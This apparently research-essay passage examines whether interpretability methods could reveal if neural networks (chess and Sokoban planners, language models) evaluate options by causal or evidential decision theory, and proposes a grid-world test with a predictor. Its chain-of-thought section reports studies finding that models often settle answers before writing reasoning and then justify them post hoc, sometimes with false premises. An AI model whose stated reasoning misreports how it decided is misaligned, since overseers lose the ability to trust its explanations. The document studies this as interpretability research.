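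A trained network's weights don't change during a game, and none of the studies of Leela reports that it represents uncertainty about its own weights. Without such uncertainty, its forecast of the opponent's reply can depend only on the position after the move, so the forecast is the same under causal and evidential evaluation.

If both players instead wrote down their moves at the same time and revealed them together, a player's move could no longer affect its copy's move through the board. The only remaining link between the moves would be the shared weights. The game would then have the same structure as the twin prisoner's dilemma, where causal and evidential evaluation can give different results.

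### Drawing the agent's rule into the graph

MacDermott and colleagues use *mechanised causal graphs* to show where the theories part. Besides the usual variables, such a graph contains a separate node for the mechanism that sets each variable. For a decision, the mechanism is the agent's decision rule, meaning whatever determines how it would choose. Their graph of Newcomb's problem has two chains that start at this rule and end at the payoff:

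decision rule → choice → payoff

decision rule → method of prediction → prediction → payoff

An evidential evaluator infers from its choice which rule produced it, and from the rule what was predicted. Taking one box suggests a one-boxing rule, which makes a full box more likely. A causal evaluator treats the choice as set from outside, which removes the arrow from the rule to the choice. The choice is then no longer evidence about the rule, so the evaluator's beliefs about the prediction don't change. An evaluator using functional decision theory intervenes on the rule itself, which affects both the choice and the prediction.

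So the two main theories disagree when choosing changes the agent's beliefs about the mechanism behind its choices, and something else that matters to the payoff also depends on that mechanism. According to the tickle defence, an agent who knows its own beliefs and desires learns nothing about that mechanism from its choice. As *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) explains, Eells assumed that a common cause couldn't influence the act by changing the agent's decision rule. He needed this assumption because, as the graph shows, if the rule can vary, knowing one's beliefs and desires may not be enough to predict one's choice.

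Observation can also remove the disagreement between causal and evidential evaluation. In a variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second box if it expects that the agent, on seeing it full, would take only that box. An agent that sees the contents learns nothing more about them from its choice. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that causal and evidential agents both take both boxes here. The two evaluations therefore coincide, as they do in chess. Functional decision theory still recommends taking one box because, on their account, it scores decision rules without conditioning on the observation. Showing that causal and evidential scores agree therefore doesn't by itself show that functional scores agree with them.

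Chess against a copy has a similar graph:

decision rule → move → new position → reply → result

decision rule ← shared weights → opponent's rule → reply → result

If the weights are known, a move gives no further evidence about the reply through them, and it bears on the reply only by changing the position. If the players wrote their moves down in secret, the reply could not depend on the new position. Sokoban has no opponent, so the only other things that depend on the agent's decision rule are its own later moves.

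### Plans of several steps

*Sequential Extensions* finds two natural ways to extend evidential theory to a series of actions. An *action-evidential* agent treats only its next action as evidence about what will happen next. A *policy-evidential* agent also treats the actions it would take afterwards as evidence. Causal theory has only one extension, because setting a later action from outside gives no evidence about what came before it.

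A two-step version of Newcomb's problem shows the difference. The agent may first look inside the opaque box, at no cost, and then decides which boxes to take. The predictor is 99% accurate, and the box is full half the time. The paper scores these plans, among others, as follows:

| Plan | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | $500,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
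| Look, then take both | $501,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | $11,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |

In the first plan, the agent takes one box whatever it finds. The decision to look isn't evidence about the contents, so the action-evidential agent expects a full box half the time. The policy-evidential agent counts its later one-boxing as evidence and expects a full box 99% of the time. Neither would carry out this plan, because after seeing the contents each would prefer to take both boxes. Both therefore decline to look and then take one box. The causal agent takes both boxes and doesn't care whether it looks first.

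The paper also proves that the causal and action-evidential agents always agree if there is only one possible hidden state, since nothing is then left for the action to reveal. A policy-evidential agent may still disagree with them. Suppose that a chess move has two equally likely replies, X and Y, and the player has planned an answer to each. It expects to go through with the planned answer 90% of the time after X, but only 30% of the time after Y. Among the games in which it follows its plan, the share with reply X is

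0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

A policy-evidential evaluator would use 0.75 as the probability of X, while the other two would use 0.5. The difference disappears if the player is equally sure of following its plan after both replies. It can't arise in Sokoban, because each move determines the next board. So in chess, causal evaluation coincides with evidential evaluation as defined at the start, which conditions on the present action, but not with every way of extending evidential evaluation to plans.

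### One transition model for both rules

Gasse and colleagues show that when an agent learns a transition model from its own experience, P(*o* | *a*, *s*) equals P(*o* | do(*a*), *s*), where *s* is the agent's history of observations. The same is true when it learns from records of other players, provided they had no information that the agent lacks. Gasse and colleagues point out that someone playing an Atari game presumably sees only the screen.

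Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, write the standard equations for expected future reward with do(*a*), where most textbooks use ordinary conditional probabilities. In a fully observed game, the probabilities are the same in both versions. The weights in the Sokoban network that encode where a push takes a box could therefore serve either rule. Even if researchers worked out every step by which that network or Leela handles ordinary positions, they would find one set of probabilities and one set of scores, consistent with both causal and evidential evaluation.

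Causal and evidential evaluation could differ in a network that learns from actors who know more than it does. In another example from Gasse and colleagues, a self-driving car learns from human drivers who can see further to the side than its camera. The drivers brake when somebody is about to step into the road, and the person then walks into the camera's view. From these recordings, the car could learn that braking makes pedestrians appear and conclude that it should never brake. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that in such cases, methods for evaluating policies have to use interventional probabilities.

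A causal evaluator that had wrongly learned P(*o* | *a*) as the effect of braking would make the same choice as an evidential evaluator, so finding the mistaken belief inside the car would not show which rule it uses. To tell the two apart, an inspector would have to know whether the network represents the pedestrian as already there before the car brakes.

### Is there a fact about a rule that has never mattered?

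Asking which rule a network follows can be meaningful even if both descriptions fit everything it computes on ordinary boards. For example, one income tax program might add foreign income while another ignores it. If no client so far has had foreign income, the programs have always given the same results, but anyone who reads the code can see that they differ.

A network could contain a similar difference. It might have a step that revises its beliefs about hidden facts whenever it considers an action. In a fully observed game, this step would leave every belief unchanged, so the network's moves would not reveal it. Researchers could detect it by inserting a belief that ties the action to some hidden fact and checking whether the action's score changes. If it does, there is a fact about which rule the network uses, even though the step has never affected a move.

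A third tax program might have no field for foreign income, so how it would treat such income depends on how a programmer later extends it. The Sokoban network looks more like this program. Researchers have found parts that track routes, targets and obstacles, but nothing that represents a hidden fact linked to the network's own choices. The evidence isn't conclusive, because some of the network's channels remain unexplained. But if its model contains no such facts, the causal and evidential formulas describe the same calculation, so nothing inside the network makes one label more accurate than the other.

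The label also depends on how a model divides up what the agent doesn't know. *Sequential Extensions* shows that one can rewrite any model with hidden states so that they become ordinary chance, without changing the probabilities of anything the agent observes. In Newcomb's problem, the rewritten model gives only a 99% chance that taking one box leads to a million dollars. It no longer represents the box as full or empty before the choice. Evidential scores stay the same, but causal scores become equal to them, so a causal evaluator with this model takes one box. Someone who found the causal formula in a network would still need to know what the network's model represents as fixed before the network acts.

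The Sokoban network's input is a picture of a board, and nothing in its training made any part of that picture represent a prediction. So although its weights determine its output for every possible input, that doesn't imply there is a fact about what it would do in a Newcomb-like problem. If researchers added a symbol for a prediction, the network would respond somehow, but it might not evaluate the prediction at all. If they trained it on levels that contain a predictor, it would learn some way of handling predictions, but which way might depend on the rewards they chose, much as training on prisoner's dilemmas changed Kimi's views. Even if one rule proved easier to teach than the other, that would be a fact about how the network learns and wouldn't show that it had been following that rule before.

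The distinction between causal and evidential evaluation is more meaningful for language models, because a prompt can describe a predictor in words the model has already learned to use.

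## What a test that tells the rules apart would need, and why none exists yet

An experimenter can give a language model Newcomb's problem, with the predictor described in the prompt, and record the model's activations while it answers. Brief searches up to October 2026 found no experiment that identifies a causal or evidential rule this way, though they may have missed one. The closest attempts distinguish kinds of answer rather than the rules that produce them.

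The web page *Activation Space Viewer* displays activations from Qwen3-32B as it read 350 decision problems, each once with an answer in the style of evidential decision theory and once with an answer in the causal style. Subtracting the average activation for the causal answers from the average for the evidential answers gives a direction that separates the two. But the model was reading ready-made answers, so the direction may reflect only how the two kinds of text differ. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that observing activations establishes only associations with behaviour.

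*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) includes a "one-box-tendency" among the behaviours it tries to change. One set of instructions describes somebody who trusts predictive systems and cares about long-term outcomes, and the other describes a sceptic who prefers immediate rewards. Neither mentions causes or evidence. A vector built from this contrast could make a model take both boxes by making it impatient, which wouldn't show whether the model evaluates its options causally.

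### A problem in which the rules disagree

Neal (2026) argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that even a mediocre predictor makes the causal and evidential scores conflict. Such a predictor can sort participants into groups by facts such as where they were born or whether they have studied philosophy, then predict each person's choice from how often earlier members of their group took one box. Neal is replying to philosophers who regard Newcomb's problem as science fiction.

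In one of his examples, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and 20% to a group in which 55% do. Predicting the majority choice in each group would be right for 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To make these rates equal, the predictor predicts one box for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 13.9% of the larger group. It is then right for 77% of both one-boxers and two-boxers. At that accuracy, the evidential score is $539,000 higher for taking one box than for taking both, while the causal score is $1,000 lower.

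People's choices may depend on how accurate they think the predictor is, so the predictor has to announce an accuracy figure, watch what people do, and adjust the figure until it is true. Neal admits that this would take a lot of money and some deception of the early participants. It should cost much less with neural networks. An experimenter could train a few hundred small networks on different data, using each network's data set as its group.

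Neal adds the condition that, given a participant's choice, nothing else she knows may change the probability that the prediction is right. This condition is easy to break. A participant who knows which group she belongs to and how the predictor treats that group already knows the odds that the box is full, so the tickle defence applies and an evidential evaluator takes both boxes. Randomising can have the same effect. Suppose half the participants take one box with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2, and the predictor can tell the halves apart. The predictor is right 80% of the time, but a participant who has settled on 0.8 can work out that her box is full. The experimenter therefore has to control what information a network can have about itself.

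### A network that deliberates

If a network has only learned to take one box, it has no evaluation rule to find. Written reasoning doesn't show whether a language model is deliberating, because the model may have chosen its answer before writing the reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied models deciding whether to call an external tool. A linear probe could read the decision before the model wrote its answer, and sometimes before it wrote any reasoning. Pushing the activations along the decision's direction reversed the choice in 7 to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. The written reasoning then often justified the new choice.

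*Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* reports similar results for final answers. Its probes score above 0.9 on most tasks, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) examines what models write after researchers steer them to a wrong answer. Some of the reasoning rests on false premises, some reaches a conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises, and much of it does both.

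An early answer could come from habit, or the model may have compared its options while reading the prompt. Any comparison in such cases happens in the activations before the text begins. In other systems the text matters more. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From* (2026) edits the reasoning of a model that navigates from camera images, without changing the images or instructions. When "turn left" becomes "turn right" in the text, the decision tends to follow. This shows that the text influences the decision, but the model may just be copying the conclusion, which is part of the edited text. For Newcomb's problem, a better edit would change the stated accuracy of the predictor and leave the model to draw its own conclusion.

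### Finding the candidate, the forecast and the score

The experimenter next has to locate three things in the activations: the candidate action that the network is considering, its forecast of whether the opaque box is full, and the score it gives the candidate. They may not sit in separate activations. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this can mislead, using a tiny network that should answer yes only if both of its inputs are 1. It computes

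*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂

*h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

and answers yes if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is above 1.8, which gives the right answer for all four inputs. Suppose we guess that *h*₁ stores the first input and *h*₂ the second. We run the network on (0, 1) and replace *h*₁ with its value from a run on (1, 1), which is 0.60. If the guess were right, the network would now treat both inputs as 1 and answer yes. But the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so it answers no.

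The network does store the two inputs separately, along directions rotated by 20 degrees from the activation axes. If we rotate the activations back, swap one coordinate and undo the rotation, every swap gives the expected answer. Geiger and colleagues' distributed alignment search finds such rotations automatically. The researcher writes an algorithm that the network might follow, and the search looks for directions that behave like the algorithm's variables. Its score is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

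For Newcomb's problem, the researcher would write down two algorithms, an evidential one in which the forecast depends on the candidate and a causal one in which it doesn't. Even if the network matched one of them perfectly, the researcher would still need to check what the matching variables represent. Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word. They found what looked like a variable for whether the first word implies the second, but it turned out to hold the two words themselves, not the relation between them. Similarly, an apparent forecast of the box's contents given the candidate could be just the candidate and the predictor's accuracy, not yet combined.

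Finally, the score has to determine the choice. Leela's late layers often override a solution that ranks first in the middle layers, so a correct ranking partway through a network is not enough. If the experimenter raises an option's score, the network should choose that option. The choice should also stay the same when the experimenter changes the forecast but holds all the scores fixed, because a change would mean that the forecast affects the choice by some route other than the scores.

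### A grid world with a predictor

The design that follows is an illustration, and the searches found nobody who has run it. A network steers an agent around a small grid with two exits. Through the left exit the agent leaves with the opaque box, and through the right exit with both boxes. Signs show that the transparent box holds $1,000, that the opaque one holds $1,000,000 or nothing, and that the predictor's accuracy is *p*. The predictor does its work before the agent moves. The advantage of taking one box is its score minus the score of taking both:

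evidential: *p* · $1,000,000 − [(1 − *p*) · $1,000,000 + $1,000] = (2*p* − 1) · $1,000,000 − $1,000

causal: −$1,000, as in the original problem

The evidential advantage rises from zero at *p* = 0.5005 to $199,000 at 0.6 and $799,000 at 0.9, while the causal advantage is the same at every *p*.

Rewarding the network for its choices on these boards would teach it which exit earns more reward, so the experimenter should train forecasting and choosing separately. On some boards, the network watches other networks choose and forecasts whether their box is full. On others, it chooses for itself, but a coin toss decides whether the box is full, and the right-hand exit sometimes carries a penalty so that the better exit varies. Only the test boards combine its own choice with a predictor. By then it has learned that networks that take one box usually find it full, and the test is whether it applies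 this to its own candidate actions.

To separate myopic from far-sighted evaluation, the test must include a later reward that the action causes. Suppose leaving by the left exit opens a gate to another reward on the next board. The table shows the effect of three changes inside the network, starting from *p* = 0.9 and no later reward. The first row shows the forecast, and the other two show the advantage of one box.

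| Change to what the network represents | Causal, far-sighted | Causal, myopic | Evidential, far-sighted | Evidential, myopic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate, from both boxes to one | Forecast unchanged | Forecast unchanged | Full box: 0.1 → 0.9 | Full box: 0.1 → 0.9 |
| Accuracy, from 0.9 to 0.6 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Falls by $600,000 | Falls by $600,000 |
| Later reward, from nothing to $3,000 | Rises by $3,000 | Unchanged | Rises by $3,000 | Unchanged |

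The advantage is more reliable evidence than either score alone. Suppose a causal evaluator uses information about itself to assign a 20% probability to taking one box. When the represented accuracy *p* is 0.9, it assigns a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 to the box being full. When *p* is 0.6, that probability is 0.44. Lowering *p* from 0.9 to 0.6 therefore raises both of its scores by $180,000 and leaves the advantage unchanged. An experimenter who measured only one score might mistake the network for an evidential evaluator.

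A reward of $3,000 makes little difference to an advantage of $799,000, so the experimenter should test for myopia at *p* = 0.5, where all four evaluators initially give the left exit an advantage of −$1,000. The reward raises that advantage to $2,000 for the far-sighted evaluators, so they switch to the left exit, while the myopic ones keep going right.

### Other explanations for the same result

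A trained habit could reproduce part of this pattern. For example, a network might go left whenever the sign shows a high accuracy, and changing the accuracy it represents would then change its choice. To rule this out, the experimenter can vary the money. If the transparent box holds *K* and the opaque one may hold *M*, an evidential evaluator switches at

*p* = ½ + *K* / (2*M*)

With $500,000 in the transparent box, a network that evaluates its options should switch at *p* = 0.75, whereas a habit tied to the sign would keep its old switching point. A more complex shortcut could compute (2*p* − 1) · *M* − *K* directly, without representing either exit as a candidate, and would pass every test that varies the amounts. Adding a third exit with different contents should expose this shortcut, because it has no way to score a new option.

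Functional decision theory is harder to rule out, because it also recommends one box if the predictor runs a copy of the network. But if the prediction comes from group statistics, and the other networks in the group run different decision procedures, the output of this network's procedure would not affect the prediction. The functional formula then seems to favour taking both boxes, while the evidential score depends only on the predictor's accuracy. Comparing the two kinds of predictor at the same accuracy could therefore distinguish the two theories. The comparison would fail if networks trained on the same data had learned the same procedure.

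A copy also allows a causal evaluator to take one box. Neal notes that a predictor could duplicate a digital participant exactly, which is probably impossible with a person. The participant then can't tell whether it is the copy, whose choice determines what goes into the opaque box, or the original. Neal assumes that it gives each possibility a probability of one half, and that it wants the original to get the money either way. The causal advantage of one box is then

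½ · $1,000,000 − ½ · $1,000 = $499,500

at any accuracy, while the evidential advantage is $999,000 × *p*. Even a slight suspicion is enough, since the causal advantage is positive if the probability of being the copy exceeds about 0.1%.

In Neal's version the predictor errs because the simulated person sometimes chooses differently from the real one. An exact copy on the grid would always choose the same, so the experimenter would have to introduce errors by filling the box wrongly with probability 1 − *p*. The copy's choice then changes the chance of a full box by only 2*p* − 1, and the causal advantage becomes

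½ · (2*p* − 1) · $1,000,000 − ½ · $1,000

This is exactly half the evidential advantage at every accuracy, so the two evaluators switch at the same point and always make the same choice. Behavioural tests with this predictor cannot tell them apart.

| Evaluator, with an accurate predictor | Predictor uses group statistics | Predictor runs a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Causal, sure that it is the original | Both boxes | Both boxes |
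| Causal, unsure whether it is the copy | Both boxes | One box |
| Evidential | One box | One box |
| Functional | Both boxes | One box |

The functional evaluator and the unsure causal evaluator match in both columns. To tell them apart, the experimenter would have to find and remove the network's belief that it might be the copy. The causal evaluator should then take both boxes, while the functional evaluator should still take only one. A small grid network has no obvious reason to hold this belief, but a language model might have learned it from its training text.

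### Networks with a known rule

Before using such a test on an unfamiliar network, researchers should check that it gives the right answer on model organisms, which here means networks built to follow a known rule. The closest attempt so far is a project that Garriga-Alonso (2023) described as work in progress in *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*. He built toy networks with known rewards planted in them to test whether probes could recover those rewards. He found it very easy to work out how the first networks planned, but came to think that they were unrealistic. He hypothesized that a planning network holds candidate plans, each with an evaluation of how well it serves the objective, and that probes could detect these plans and evaluations. He avoided language models because probing for their goals seemed hard.

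He was then starting to train the kind of Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues later analyzed. In that network, the path channels hold the candidate plans, but nobody has shown that they measure expected reward. A planted reward also determines only a network's goal, not whether the network treats its own actions as evidence.

Researchers at DeepMind have studied how to control that difference, as part of their work on a fault in models that learn by predicting sequences. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes a model that learns from the records of a stock trader whose private information makes every trade profitable. Like the self-driving car in the previous section, the model learns from somebody who has information it lacks. When it imitates the trader, it treats its own trades as evidence of the same information, so it predicts a profit from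 any trade it makes.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, trace the fault to conditioning on one's own actions. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) retells their simplest example, in which one box holds a prize and another a frog. Let *θ* be the location of the prize. A model that has opened box *a* can update in either of two ways:

conditioning: P(*θ* | *a*) ∝ P(*θ*) · P(*a* | *θ*)

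intervening: P(*θ* | do(*a*)) = P(*θ*)

Suppose the model has learned from an expert who always opens the box with the prize, and it now picks the left of two boxes by guessing. If it conditions on its choice, it becomes certain that the prize is on the left, but if it treats the choice as an intervention, its probability for the left box stays at 50%. The two methods agree if the model can see where the prize is, just as causal and evidential scores agree in chess.

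Ortega and colleagues show that the training signal determines which update a model learns. A model learns to condition from factual error signals, which compare its predictions with what happened in the data, and to intervene from counterfactual ones, which correct it using what should have happened in its own situation. Training with each signal is a promising way to produce a matched pair of networks, one for each rule. But researchers would have to extend the method, because it concerns how a model updates after acting, and an evaluator has to update for each candidate action before it acts.

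Training also leaves some doubt about what a network has learned. Researchers could remove that doubt by writing the rule into the weights by hand. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, did this for a simpler task, checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count, converted each into a transformer and generated 100 variants of each. Researchers could do the same with the causal and evidential formulas. These networks would probably be as unrealistic as Garriga-Alonso's first ones, so success on them would be only a minimum requirement.

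### Interventions that create unnatural states

Changing an activation can put a network into a state it would never reach by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. In their example, a network's natural states for some class of input are pairs of activations within a distance *r* of a centre. Combining the first activation from a state at (*r*, 0) with the second from a state at (0, *r*), both measured from that centre, gives (*r*, *r*). This state is about 1.41*r* from the centre, outside the natural range. The researchers also found such shifts in practice with three common methods, including distributed alignment search.

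Some shifts are harmless because they do not affect what later layers compute. Others activate pathways that ordinary inputs do not, and those pathways may produce the behaviour the researcher predicted, so a confirmed prediction can be misleading.

The problem is acute for the grid world. To find out whether the forecast depends on the candidate, an experimenter has to pair "one box" with "empty". At an accuracy of 0.99, the network will have seen this pair in only 1% of the episodes in which another network took one box. It helps to include low accuracies in training, because at 0.6 the pair comes up in 40% of such episodes. In what they call an initial step, Grant and colleagues also propose adding a penalty to the search for directions to keep altered activations close to natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty reduced the shift without making the interventions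 less accurate.

### Several explanations for one network

Even the results of clean interventions may fit more than one algorithm. Sun and Toneva cite a proof that the relation between algorithms and the circuits that implement them is many-to-many, so finding one matching algorithm doesn't rule out others. Grant and colleagues mention a related argument that, under certain assumptions, a flexible enough search can align any algorithm with a network. Limiting the search to simple rotations makes it less flexible but doesn't guarantee that only one algorithm will fit.

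Sun and Toneva suggest comparing networks with each other instead. Their method makes variants of a network that follow the same algorithm by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour. It then checks whether a second network's activations resemble the variants' activations about as closely as the original's do. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.43 among the networks that sort and 0.01 between those and the networks that count.

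With this method, researchers could compare an unfamiliar network with causal and evidential model organisms without first describing the network's algorithm. But a causal and an evidential evaluator might differ only in the step that updates the forecast. They could be as similar as two sorting algorithms, and any difference between their scores might be too small to rely on.

Statistical practice is a further weakness. According to Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, researchers usually report a single figure for how well an intervention worked, although they may have watched the results come in and adjusted the test along the way. With a fixed number of trials *n*, a standard bound puts the true success rate within

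√(ln(2/δ) / 2*n*)

of the observed one, where δ is the accepted chance of error. At δ = 0.05, a margin of 5 percentage points takes 738 trials. A researcher who checks after every trial and stops when the results look good can't use that margin. Asiaee's simplest correction replaces δ with 6δ / (π²*n*²), which widens the margin after 738 trials to about 11 points. A more refined version needs far fewer trials.

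Asiaee also asks researchers to state which inputs and interventions a result covers. In the grid world, a success rate averaged over accuracies from 0.9 to 1 would provide little evidence about behaviour near 0.5005. These methods control only sampling error. A network that follows a shortcut could pass thousands of trials, with a very narrow margin of error, if no board has a third exit.

### Missing materials and problems of principle

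Most of the obstacles are practical. The planning networks that researchers understand best play games in which causal and evidential evaluation give the same results. Language models can be given problems that involve a predictor, but nobody has located the scores they give their options, and the searches found no model organisms with a known causal or evidential rule. Researchers could try to build what is missing with existing methods. The network could be as small as the Sokoban network, and the predictor needs only group statistics. This might fail because a small network trained on separate parts of the problem may never learn to combine them.

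Even if the materials were built, training a network to handle predictions may create the rule that the test then detects, for the reasons given in the previous section. A positive result on the grid would therefore apply only to that network after that training, and other networks would need their own tests.

Researchers also disagree about whether goals are objective properties of a system. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from a network's internals. One definition they criticise treats a mouse as seeking cheese to the extent that this goal predicts its movements. If the maze contains no cheese, every route serves the goal equally well, so random wandering looks the same as seeking. If the maze does contain cheese, the mouse's movements could fit a desire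 for that piece, for any piece, or just to stop being hungry.

Rajcic and Søgaard think that looking inside a network solves some of these problems but not all. In one study they discuss, researchers trained classifiers on activations from networks with frequent or rare feedback. The researchers counted rare feedback as the mark of goal-directedness, and what such a classifier detects depends on that choice. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that this kind of measurement shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

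Their objection applies to part of the grid-world test. An experimenter who calls a number inside the network a score has to say what it is a score of, and several goals may fit. Planting a known reward narrows the choice in model organisms, but not in a network that somebody else has trained. The first row of the grid-world table depends less on the choice of goal. Without deciding which goal the network has, an experimenter can establish whether changing the candidate moves the forecast from 0.1 to 0.9.
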